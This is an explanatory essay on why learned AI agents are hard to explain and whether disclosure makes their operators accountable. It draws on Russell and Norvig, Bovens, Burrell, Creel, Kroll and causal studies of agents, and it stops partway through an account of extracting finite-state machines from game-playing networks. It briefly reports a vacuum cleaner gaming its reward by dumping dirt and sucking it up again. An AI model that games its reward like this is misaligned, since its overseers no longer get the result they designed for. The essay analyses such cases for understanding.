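# Why Learned Agents Are Hard to Explain, and Whether Transparency Can Make Them Accountable

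## Agents, policies and the demand for an account

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that fill in web forms on someone's behalf are all agents. Most of the agents that people now argue about are learned, which means that engineers set up a training process and that process determines how the agent acts in each situation. Anyone with access to such an agent can observe its inputs and outputs, but it is much harder to explain why a particular input led to a particular output, often for the engineers as much as for outsiders.

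The difficulty of explaining learned systems matters most where organisations use them to make decisions about people. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment among the fields where automated decisions are already made. Governments, regulators and civil society groups have responded with calls for transparency, meaning the disclosure of information about a system, such as its code, data or records. They hope that people with access to this information can hold someone to account for what the system does. Judging whether they can requires some knowledge of how a learned agent acquires its behaviour, and a definition of accountability precise enough to test.

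### A vacuum cleaner in two squares

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Even a pocket calculator qualifies, since it could be viewed as choosing to display "4", though Russell and Norvig add that this view would hardly help anyone understand calculators. A percept is what an agent takes in at one instant, and its percept history is everything it has perceived so far, in order. The agent's choice of action can depend on anything in that history, but not on anything it has not perceived.

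Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. One simple way for it to behave is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. Here is the start of that behaviour, written out as a table:

| Percept history | Action |
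|---|---|
| [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| [B, Clean] | Left |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| [A, Clean], [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Clean], [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| … | … |

The agent function, as Russell and Norvig call it, maps every possible percept history to an action. It describes the agent purely from outside. In principle, an experimenter could write it out as a table by feeding the agent every history and recording what it did, repeating each history many times if the agent acts partly at random. The table would be infinite unless someone limited the length of the histories.

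The two longer histories look odd because this cleaner goes right whenever it finds A clean, so as long as its wheels work, its next percept will come from B. The agent function includes them anyway because it covers everything the agent could perceive, even what its own behavior keeps it from perceiving.

The agent program is whatever inside the machine computes the action. For the vacuum cleaner, three lines of code are enough: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if in A, go right; otherwise, if in B, go left. A different program could keep the entire table in memory, add each new percept to a stored history and look up the matching row. The two programs have the same agent function but almost nothing else in common. Outside toy worlds, the lookup program is unworkable because the table soon outgrows any possible memory. Russell and Norvig see the central task of the field as finding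 small programs that produce the same behavior as vast tables. They cite as a precedent the printed tables of square roots that engineers once carried, which were replaced by a five-line program on a calculator.

The three-line program uses only the current percept. If the cleaner loses its location sensor and can detect only dirt, it can't tell which way to go when the floor is clean. Always going left fails forever if it starts in A, as does always going right if it starts in B. Tossing a coin would get it to the other square in two steps on average, as Russell and Norvig point out, but a little memory does better. The program can store one number, which starts at 0. When the floor is clean, the cleaner goes left and changes the number to 1 if it is 0, or goes right and changes it back to 0 if it is 1. This gets the cleaner to the other square within two moves wherever it starts.

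That stored number is a simple version of a hidden state, the set of numbers a network uses to carry forward information from its percept history. Someone who opened the cleaner and found a 1 would learn nothing from it without knowing how the program uses it.

Larger agents need a hidden state for the same reason. Keeping the full history would take an unbounded amount of memory, as *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so the agent keeps a finite internal state and updates it at every step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general scheme, which in words comes to this:

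- new state = update(old state, last action, new observation)
- next action = policy(new state)

Murphy gives the example of a maze, where the same view of a door could come from many different places, each of which may call for a different action. The current view is therefore not enough to choose an action. A recurrent neural network passes internal numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next, and these serve as a running summary of the observations so far. No one decides in advance what each number will represent.

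Agents built on language models fit the same scheme. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the history as the sequence of past observations, actions and rewards, and the policy as a mapping from that history to a probability for each possible action. The actions are mostly text. According to *Represented but Not Used* (2026), at each step the model receives the current observation and the record of the interaction. It forms a hidden representation of them at each layer, and these representations determine the probabilities of the available actions.

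### How an agent learns its policy

A policy is the rule that turns an agent's percept history into its next action. A person wrote the vacuum cleaner's three-line policy. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction to learning from reward, describes policies that nobody writes by hand, which are functions with many adjustable parameters, such as the weights and biases of a neural network.

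Each unit in a simple network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve to the next layer. The network takes in observations as numbers and produces a score for each action, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities. OpenAI's sample network has two inner layers of 64 units each. Fitted to the vacuum world, with two input numbers (which square the agent is in and whether that square is dirty) and four possible actions, it would have 4,612 weights and biases for a job that takes three lines of code, and large language models have billions.

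Weights and hidden state are easy to confuse. The weights hold what the agent learned in training and usually stay fixed afterwards, while the hidden state changes with every percept.

To train a network by reward, a designer writes down a scoring rule. Under Russell and Norvig's rule for the vacuum world, the cleaner runs for 1,000 steps and earns a point per clean square at every step. The weights start out random, so the cleaner acts haphazardly at first. A training algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction makes the actions that led to higher scores more probable. If θ is the weights and J(θ) is the policy's expected total reward, each round replaces θ with θ + α∇J(θ), where ∇J(θ) is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest and α is the size of the step. These are called policy gradient methods. In another family, which includes Q-learning, the network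 learns to estimate the total reward that would follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If training goes well, the cleaner ends up sucking when it finds dirt, although its 4,612 numbers include no line that reads "if dirty, suck".

The scoring rule is a poor guide to the resulting policy, and a designer who knows exactly what the reward was may still be surprised by the agent's conduct. Russell and Norvig observe that if the designer rewards the amount of dirt the cleaner picks up, the cleaner can score best by sucking up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and sucking it up again.

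Training by example works in much the same way, except that the score measures how closely the network's output matches a recorded one, such as the move a human expert made or the next word in a text. Language models are trained on very large bodies of text, and often then trained further by reward. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models like the company's own, Claude, learn their own strategies for solving problems during training, and that these strategies arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

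Better engineering habits would not have prevented any of this, because the attraction of learning from the start was that nobody had to write the rule by hand. Russell and Norvig trace the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 estimated the labour of programming an intelligent machine by hand and concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". People still choose the reward or the examples, the shape of the network and the algorithm that adjusts it, but they do not choose the resulting rule.

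### What it means to hold someone to account

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, compares the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The paper proposes a narrower definition, meant to let a researcher check whether a given official or agency was accountable.

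On this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of the definition rules something out. A press office that informs the general public is not giving an account, because it addresses no particular forum. An actor that is free to say as much or as little as it likes is under no obligation, although an obligation can be informal or even voluntary. The forum must also be able to question the actor. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition and stop at reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because that possibility separates being held to account from the non-committal provision of information. "Consequences"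 is deliberately wider than "sanctions", since many ombudsmen obtain redress without any power to punish, and a forum may also reward the actor.

The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor is an individual or an organisation, even when the conduct in question involves an algorithm. A court can fine a bank that uses a model, for example, but not the model's weights. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) cites a survey by Maranke Wieringa, which found that work on algorithmic accountability typically follows Bovens and treats the algorithmic system as the thing the actor must explain. Cobbe and colleagues likewise define automated decision-making to cover decisions that people or legal entities make by means of automated processes.

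Regulators investigated the Apple Card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. In Bovens's terms, the regulators were the forum, the companies behind the card were the actor, and the setting of credit limits was the conduct. The right actor is often harder to identify, because different people commission a learned system, select its training data, train and test it, and put it to use. Bovens calls this general difficulty the problem of many hands. One common answer, which courts in particular favour, is to hold the whole organisation to account and leave it to work out who did what.

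Whoever the actor is, it owes the forum an explanation. A bank that sets credit limits by a written formula can point to the line that produced a customer's limit. If a learned policy produced the limit, there is no such line, and the bank has to find out why its own system produced that result before it can tell anyone else. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen as saying that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", and it is hard to assign causality within a process that no one can follow.

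### The argument about disclosure

These ideas combine into an argument that runs, in one form or another, through much of the writing on automated decisions:

1. Outsiders can see a learned agent's inputs and outputs.
2. Inputs and outputs do not settle why the agent acts as it does.
3. Disclosing the agent's data or code does not supply the reason.
4. Accountability needs a reason that the forum can follow.

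Therefore, disclosure alone does not secure accountability.

Premises 1 and 2 together describe a black box. Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, uses the term for a system whose inputs and outputs we can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other, either because its owner keeps the workings secret or because they are too hard to understand. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) illustrates premise 2 with an example from discrimination law. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot know whether an individual decision was based partly on legally protected information, although testing a broad set of inputs can reveal some kinds of discrimination. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives a technical reason to think the problem is fundamental: optimisation often produces complicated and unintuitive mathematical relationships between inputs and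 outputs.

Premise 3 is that even if a company published the examples its agent learned from, the training code and the weights, a reader would still not know why the agent took a given action. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) asked whether transparency would help restore accountability for machine-learned decisions, as its advocates often claimed. The paper also examined several objections to full disclosure, including the loss of privacy when datasets become public.

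Premise 4 is a claim about accountability, and no experiment on an agent could establish it. It draws on the parts of Bovens's definition in which the forum questions the actor's explanation and judges the actor's conduct. A forum that cannot follow the explanation is badly placed to do either. Cobbe and colleagues similarly say that the information an actor gives should help the forum deliberate effectively.

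The word "alone" limits the conclusion. Someone who accepts all four premises can still think disclosure is useful, or even essential, when combined with something else.

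## What it means to call a learned system a black box

Pasquale defines a black box as a system whose workings are either secret or too hard to understand. A leaked file would end the secrecy, but it wouldn't help someone who couldn't understand it. People who call a system a black box may mean either of these things, or several others, and the remedies have little in common.

### Where opacity comes from

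In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Other systems are open to inspection, but most people lack the technical training to read them. The third source is the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to work.

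Burrell traces this last source to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason. A loan officer thinks about income and missed payments, but training settles on whatever combination of thousands of numbers scores best. Nothing in the process makes such combinations correspond to concepts the loan officer could name.

Secrecy should be the easiest of these to fix, because someone already has the information. Owners usually object that disclosure would let people game the system or would give away trade secrets. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that such objections can also hide self-serving behaviour by decision-makers. It concludes that much less secrecy is justified than people commonly assume, because an owner can disclose in stages, in part, or only to certain audiences.

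### Opaque to whom, and for what

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that writers on AI sometimes use "opaque" for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people trying to understand it. The most influential definition in philosophy is about the people. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to them if, given their nature, they could not know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and too complex for any person or team to reproduce.

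Much depends on what counts as "relevant". Two mathematicians may read the same proof and disagree about whether a step matters to it or is too trivial to mention. Someone can also know every step and still miss what they wanted to know. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce only a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would find the turbulence in it.

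Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, fills the gap by tying relevance to explanation. An element is relevant to someone if they can cite it to explain what the system did, and which elements those are depends on the person's job. Zednik's example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant:

| Person | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Bank teller who enters the data | That a date of birth goes in as YYYYMMDD |
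| Back-office employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Regulator | Whether the system has learned to link a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Engineer | Which internal variables lead from the input to the output |

Only the engineer needs an answer in terms of the system's internal variables. Zednik says that for several of the others, making the system transparent means "looking out" at the world it deals with, not looking inside it. That seems to describe the kind of answer the regulator wants, though someone may still have to look inside the system to get it.

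If opacity depends on the person, it can also shrink. Zednik reads the "impossible" in Humphreys's definition as a practical matter of time, money and computing power, so better tools would make fewer systems essentially opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish more firmly between systems that are opaque only in practice and systems that are opaque in principle, which no human is in a position to understand. A system may be opaque only in practice because, for instance, a competent reader would need longer to review the model than the few weeks before its developers retrain it. But the causes they list for opacity in principle include mathematics that nobody has worked out yet, an obstacle that sometimes goes away.

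### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what a skilled builder with full access to a program might still not know about it. Creel identifies three things to know: the algorithm the program follows as a whole, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened on a particular run. Creel calls knowledge of each a form of transparency. Transparency in this sense requires more than disclosure, because someone can have a copy of the code without knowing how it works.

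The algorithm is the set of high-level rules that turn an input into an output, such as the vacuum cleaner's policy. Programmers could write that policy in a dozen languages, and a person could know the policy without knowing about the bugs in any given version. In Creel's example from cosmology, scientists on a dark energy survey already understood their model, but they found coding errors unknown to their field when they ran it through two standard software packages and compared the results.

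The reverse can also happen. Climate modellers join many smaller models together and patch the joins with code that has no theoretical motivation and is needed only to keep the whole model from breaking. Even if the people who wrote a patch know exactly what it does, there may be nobody who can say what algorithm the patched model follows.

Knowledge of a run includes the actual machine and data used. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data, and reading the code would not reveal this. Creel also mentions the scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. If these rely on prior arrests, and police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the bias is in the data and can't be seen in the code. For a learned agent, the data of a run include the whole percept history, so an investigator who has only the latest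 observation may be unable to reproduce the action, let alone explain it.

Neural networks fit this scheme awkwardly. With the weights and an input image, an engineer can trace the response of every unit in a smaller network through to the final classification, and in that sense knows how the code works. But the engineer still can't say why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. In Creel's terms, the engineer lacks knowledge of the algorithm the network has learned.

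### Not knowing how training got there

Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that does the training and one that training produces. Engineers wrote the training algorithm and know it exactly, though they may not understand the algorithm it produces. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that engineers don't understand the training either.

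Prediction opacity means that people do not know which real-world patterns a trained network has encoded, and learning opacity means that they do not understand how its weights changed during training. A borrower who asks why a model refused a loan faces the first problem, while an engineer who asks why training stalled and then worked after a small change to the settings faces the second.

Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, something whose state changes step by step under a fixed rule. The state is the list of weights, and the training data are the environment. In a network that learns from labelled examples, each weight moves much as in training by reward, but so as to lower an error:

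new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × gᵢ(w)

Here gᵢ(w) is the rate at which the error on the current example would increase as weight wᵢ increased, and ε is the step size. Because gᵢ depends on all the weights in the network, each weight's update affects the later updates of the others. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback may be why researchers struggle to find a usable theory of how the weights of realistic networks evolve. Researchers instead run experiments and generalise from the results, which brings the usual problems of experimental work, such as tests that favour the result the experimenter hoped for.

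Training can also depend heavily on where it starts. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with an equation from population biology, in which each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 becomes 0.53, while 0.52 becomes 0.996. For networks, they cite work by Glorot and Bengio in which two methods of drawing the random starting weights, differing only in their settings, led to test errors as much as 12% apart. A network studied by He and colleagues learned its task with one method but failed to with another. These experiments varied the method, not the individual weights, so the parallel with the equation is fairly loose. Stein and Raidl admit that a lot depends on what counts as a small change.

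Koh and Liang changed one training image too slightly for a person to see, and this flipped the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples also matters. When Bengio and colleagues trained a network to sort shapes, its accuracy on new shapes depended on whether it was trained on easy ones first, and for how long.

The researchers have the code, the data and the settings, which together completely describe the process. No meteorologist has such a description of the weather. Even with this access, the researchers can't say in advance, even roughly, what a given change will lead to.

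Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, and that looking for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable models from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". Their argument supports this much better for how a network learns than for how a trained network makes predictions. Someone can understand how a finished clock works without knowing how the clockmaker designed it, and the same may be true of a finished network. They also discuss only networks that learn from labelled examples and pass information in one direction. When an agent is trained by reward, its current policy affects what it observes next and therefore what it learns from, which should, if anything, make its training harder to foresee.

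### Three black boxes

Suppose a lender uses a secret rule. An applicant gets one point for each missed payment in the past two years and two points for having been in the current job for less than a year, and the lender refuses anyone with three points or more. The rule is as much a black box to applicants as any neural network, but it isn't one to the lender's staff. The opacity comes from secrecy, so publishing the rule would remove nearly all of it. Applicants still wouldn't know what data the lender had applied the rule to, which might include a missed payment that never happened.

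COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, may be a real example of this. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes it as a system that is a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow.

Anyone can download the weights of some large networks, but even a skilled reader learns less from them than one might hope. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 32 years to push a single input through a network with a billion weights, and would get the same output that a computer gives almost at once. The numbers along the way would not mean much either. Demichelis (2024) writes in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that nobody can say what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. The reader has the code and can record every detail of a run, but does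 not know the learned algorithm. The developer faces this learning opacity too, but if the developer has kept the training data private, the reader also faces ordinary secrecy about where the weights came from.

A court faces a different problem when a system's engineers fully understand it but the judge lacks the technical skill to do so, as with a long, well-documented program for calculating welfare payments. The usual remedy is an expert witness, but Zednik's table suggests why that may not be enough. The court wants to know whether a claimant lost money because of something the agency was not allowed to consider. The engineers know which variables feed into which, but they may never have asked that question, and an expert who only translates the code into plain English will not answer it.

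### Is inscrutability a fallacy?

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that most people who discuss black boxes focus on the wrong thing. In Kroll's view, calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error because it shifts attention from the people who designed, built and fielded the system to the machinery. Those people chose a purpose, picked a tool for it and judged that the tool was good enough, and others can examine their reasons for that judgment.

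According to Kroll, people can understand a learned system in two ways. They can examine its design, including what the requirements were, who set them, and which alternatives the builders rejected and why, or they can measure its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Neither involves following the mechanism step by step. Makers of aviation systems, for example, give robust guarantees of safety even though those systems are very complex. Kroll grants that some builders apply a learning algorithm to data without considering what the result is for, and that such systems can be very hard to understand. But Kroll calls this malpractice and says that the inscrutability is a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness".

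This is a good answer to secrecy, which is plainly somebody's choice. It also helps the court, since a judge can weigh test results and records of design decisions without reading code. And it deals with much of the opacity of runs. As Kroll points out, computers are deterministic machines, and engineers can make any system reproducible, including one that uses randomness, so if a company cannot reconstruct what its system did last March, its own engineering is at fault.

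For the network with public weights, Kroll in effect replaces the question of why the network gave this output with the question of why anyone thought it fit for use, which can have an answer even if nobody understands the network. Doboszewski and Elder argue similarly that researchers in astronomy can show an opaque method to be reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check the results. Astronomers can compare several ways of reconstructing the same image. A lender has a harder time checking its results, because it finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans but never whether the people it refused would have.

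These arguments do not remove prediction opacity or learning opacity, and Kroll more or less acknowledges this. The paper concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, that audits are not guaranteed to uncover them, and that the people who need design information for review usually don't get it. An applicant who knows that a model performs well overall still doesn't know why it refused them or whether the refusal was a mistake. Kroll responds that a right to individual explanations would be a poor remedy anyway, because it would ignore effects on whole groups and would not give individuals real understanding.

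So the disagreement is partly about which conduct the forum is examining. Kroll has described the right kind of account if the forum is examining the bank's decision to use the model. But if it is examining the refusal of one loan, evidence about the model in general leaves out what the applicant asked about.

Kroll's argument also assumes that builders had a definite purpose and knew what they were building. That was a fair description of credit scoring in 2018. It fits less well with an agent that takes on whatever task a user types in, because there is no single purpose to test it against. It also fits less well when AI writes the code. *The VIBE-HI framework* (2026), a proposal for judging health software that people build with AI-written code, notes that programmers have always relied on libraries they hadn't read, but could at least read and reason about their own code. With AI-written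 code, the program itself becomes opaque.

### "What is it that you don't understand?"

Demichelis, whose article appeared in English in March 2026, also doubts that people are asking the right question, but for much gloomier reasons. The article's title is a question French schoolteachers ask pupils who are stuck. It is hard to answer, because a pupil who could say exactly what they were missing would already have understood a good part of the lesson.

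Demichelis argues that people who say they don't understand an algorithm may have any of three problems. They may not know how much each part of the input counted, which researchers can estimate but not determine unambiguously. They may not understand how the system works, even if they can see every calculation. Or they may want to know how it applies a concept, such as what rule it uses to call one thing a cat and another a dog.

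Demichelis thinks there is no such rule to find, and draws on two philosophers to argue this. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The linguist cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a rule for using a word would itself need interpreting, which would take another rule, and so on without end, so meaning has to come from use. Engineers could not write down the rules for recognising a cat, so they turned to neural networks and showed them examples instead. Demichelis therefore considers it nonsensical to ask for the rule afterwards.

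This proves less than it seems to. A network with fixed weights does follow a rule, in the sense that the same input always produces the same scores (give or take rounding). The rule is much too long to read, and there may be no short version in words that matches it exactly. Demichelis reserves "explainability" for accounts with no ambiguity at all, like those in mathematics, but few explanations in other fields would meet that standard. The applicant who was refused a loan is asking only whether the missed payments or the postcode made the difference, and a rough answer would be enough if it were true.

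Demichelis still supports trying to interpret these systems, arguing that even partial interpretations are useful and that, given the discrimination the systems are known to cause, not trying would be unacceptable in a liberal society. Demichelis advises studying a system's results rather than "the heart of the machine", expecting the results to be more informative than the mechanisms. Kroll differs in mood but also wants people to measure what systems do. Both assume that observers can learn a great deal about a system from the outside.

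## Why watching an agent does not reveal its reasons

How much observers can learn about an agent from the outside depends on how much of its behaviour they can see, and on whether that behaviour is enough to identify the reasons behind it. The example of the vacuum cleaner in its two squares is simple enough that we can work out both exactly.

### Counting the histories

The cleaner has four possible percepts: A clean, A dirty, B clean and B dirty. That makes 4 possible percept histories after one step, 4 × 4 = 16 after two, and 4ᵗ after t steps. Anyone who wanted to write out the agent function for every history of up to T steps would need a table with this many rows:

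4 + 4² + 4³ + … + 4ᵀ

*Intelligent Agents* gives the general formula for the number of rows in the table as the sum of |P|ᵗ for t = 1 to T, where |P| is the number of possible percepts. The cleaner has 4 possible percepts, so its total is 4 + 4² + … + 4ᵀ. Multiplying this sum by 4 gives 4² + 4³ + … + 4ᵀ⁺¹. Subtracting the original sum leaves 4ᵀ⁺¹ − 4, which is three times the original sum, so the table has (4ᵀ⁺¹ − 4) / 3 rows.

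A table with one row for each possible history has 1,398,100 rows for ten steps and about 1.5 trillion for twenty. An experimenter who tested a thousand histories a second would finish the ten-step table in 23 minutes and the twenty-step table in 46 years. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner runs for 1,000 steps, so its table would take far longer to test.

Other agents would need far larger tables. Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at 10¹⁵⁰ rows or more, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. For an automated taxi with one camera, the number of rows for an hour's driving would take hundreds of billions of digits to write down. The table grows in the same way for any system whose input is a lengthening record, such as the feed on X, which draws on each user's past engagement.

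Many of the cleaner's histories could never happen. Russell and Norvig assume that clean squares stay clean, so [A, Clean] followed by [A, Dirty] is impossible whatever the cleaner does. The cleaner's own behaviour rules out many more. A run can start in only eight ways (the cleaner is in A or B, and each square is clean or dirty), and the start determines everything that follows. Someone who watches this cleaner for ten steps can therefore see only eight of the 1,048,576 ten-step histories. Even if dirt could fall on either square at any moment, they could see only 2,048, because each percept determines where the cleaner will be next.

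The eight runs show everything the cleaner will do in an ordinary room, but they don't show why it behaves that way. Two explanations may both fit all eight runs and differ only in what they imply about histories that the cleaner never reaches by itself.

### Two cleaners that pass the same tests

Suppose a very patient experimenter puts a cleaner in a simulator and tests it on all 1.5 trillion histories of up to twenty steps. Every action matches the three-line rule: suck if the square is dirty, and otherwise move to the other square. At least two policies fit these results:

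- The steady cleaner always follows the three-line rule.
- The quitting cleaner follows the same rule unless its last 21 percepts were all [A, Dirty], in which case it moves right.

Someone might want a cleaner that quits, since a square that is still dirty after twenty attempts probably has a stain that won't come out. The two policies agree on every history in the test because none is long enough to trigger the exception. There are about 4.4 trillion histories of exactly 21 steps, and the policies disagree on only one of them. If the experimenter then tried a million of these at random, the chance of finding that one would be about 1 in 4.4 million.

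More testing does not solve the problem. If the longest test has N steps, a cleaner that quits only after N + 1 dirty readings will behave in every test like one that never quits. So no finite set of tests can determine the agent function if the tester knows nothing else about the agent.

Testers usually know more about an agent than its test results. The quitting cleaner needs at least 21 different memory values to count dirty readings, so a cleaner that can store only a 0 or a 1 can't be the quitting one. But the tests did not reveal that limit, which is a fact about the cleaner's insides. Knowing the memory's size also helps much less with a neural network, whose hidden state may consist of dozens of numbers with many decimal places each.

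Most people would still bet on the steady cleaner because its rule is shorter. That bet is sensible for a program that a person wrote but riskier for a learned policy, because training adjusts the weights only in response to histories that come up during training. If a learned cleaner first met a permanent stain after training, nobody could work out from the reward alone what it would do.

Even if the experimenter had the whole infinite table, it would show what the cleaner does in every possible case, but not why. Russell and Norvig describe agents that predict what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best serves a goal. A planning cleaner could predict the points each action would earn and take the highest-scoring one. No behaviour scores higher than the steady cleaner's under Russell and Norvig's scoring rule, so the planning cleaner's table could match the steady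 cleaner's in every row.

The steady cleaner sucks up dirt because its program links dirt to sucking, while the planning cleaner does so because it predicts that this will earn more points. If the owner started deducting a point for every move, the planning cleaner could change its behaviour at once, but the steady cleaner would keep moving back and forth between two clean squares.

Someone who only needs a clean floor can ignore this difference, but a regulator often can't. Two loan models could make the same decision on every possible application, but if only one of them estimates the applicant's ethnicity along the way, the lenders would have very different things to explain.

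### Pushing instead of watching

A female sphex wasp appears prudent when she drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in as if to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. Russell and Norvig recount that if an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away during the check, the wasp resumes from the dragging step, and she will do this dozens of times. The entomologist learns more from moving one caterpillar than from watching many undisturbed wasps.

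In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues did much the same to trained agents. They worked through six cases in small grid worlds and argued that observation alone could not answer the question in any of them. In their simulator, they could stop a run, change one thing and let the agent continue.

In one case, an agent walks up a T-shaped maze to collect a reward pill at the left or right end. The floor is either grass or sand, and in ordinary mazes each type of floor always goes with the same pill position. An agent that finds the pill might be choosing its direction based on the pill or the floor. The researchers trained one agent on only the two ordinary combinations of floor and pill position, and another on all four. In ordinary mazes, both went to the correct end at least about 99% of the time.

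The researchers then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor. The broadly trained agent still found it 99.6% of the time. The narrowly trained agent found it 53.6% of the time when it was on the left and 47.3% when it was on the right, which is about what chance would produce. When the researchers changed the floor instead, this agent's choice followed the floor about 99% of the time.

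The mathematics shows why watching could not have revealed this. Write P(left | pill left) for how often the agent goes left when the pill happens to be there, and P(left | do(pill left)) for how often it goes left when someone has put the pill there. Then, adding up over the two types of floor f:

- P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f | pill left)
- P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f)

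The two sums differ only in the last factor. In ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum has only one nonzero term. An agent that relies only on the floor always chooses correctly and scores 1. In the second sum, each floor has a weight of one half. The same agent goes left on one floor and right on the other, so it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, close to what the researchers measured. Calculating the second sum requires knowing what the agent does with a combination of floor and pill that never occurs in ordinary mazes, so watching the agent in those mazes is not enough.

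Another case involved memory. A grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor indicated which end of the maze had the reward. The agent could see only the tiles right next to it, so the cue was out of sight by the time it had to turn. One agent had a recurrent layer in which to store the cue and the other had no internal memory, yet both chose correctly at least 97% of the time.

The agent without memory managed this by walking along the wall on the side where it would later turn. Its position recorded the cue, so it didn't need to store anything internally. To test for this, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall after three steps. The agent with internal memory went back and still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The success rate of the agent without memory fell to 10.7% for one cue and 0.4% for the other. Anyone who had only watched that agent solve the maze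 would have had good reason to think it remembered the cue internally.

Sometimes watching agents provides no evidence of why they act as they do. Déletang and colleagues placed a red and a blue agent in a corridor, where one picked a direction at random and the other copied it in the same time step, with occasional random moves. The probability that blue was the leader stayed at 50% however the agents were seen to move. When the researchers forced red to go left and blue went right, that probability rose to 82%.

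A push works because it creates a percept history that the agent would not have reached by itself, which fills in a missing row of its table. The experimenter can fill in only a few rows, though, and has to guess which ones matter. Déletang and colleagues say that coming up with the right hypothesis is the main difficulty, that the work can be very laborious, and that they don't know how to scale it up. The floor was easy to suspect because the maze had almost nothing else in it. A loan model may use hundreds of variables, any of which could play the role the floor played in the maze.

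The experiments also don't show how the network works internally. The finding that this agent bases its decisions on the floor is useful and easy to understand, but we still don't know how the network recognises the floor or what it would do with a gravel floor.

### Turning game players into small machines

Someone with access to the network can look at its hidden state as well as its behaviour. An early attempt, which came before the more detailed studies of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, was by Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They started with recurrent networks that played six Atari video games. Each network had a hidden state of 32 numbers that varied continuously, so there was no list of states to write down. The researchers produced one in five steps:

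1. They let the trained network play and recorded its hidden state and its processed view of the screen at every step.
2. They trained two extra networks, one for hidden states and one for screens, to turn each record into a code and then rebuild the record from the code. Every entry in a code had to be −1, 0 or 1.
3. They inserted the extra networks into the original, so that whatever it remembered or saw had to pass through the codes. If this lowered the score, they trained the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities.
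4. They let the combined network play and listed every code that came up. Each hidden-state code became a state with an action attached, and each screen code became an observation symbol. A table then gave the next state for each pair of state and symbol.
5. They used a standard algorithm to merge states and symbols wherever this left the behaviour unchanged.

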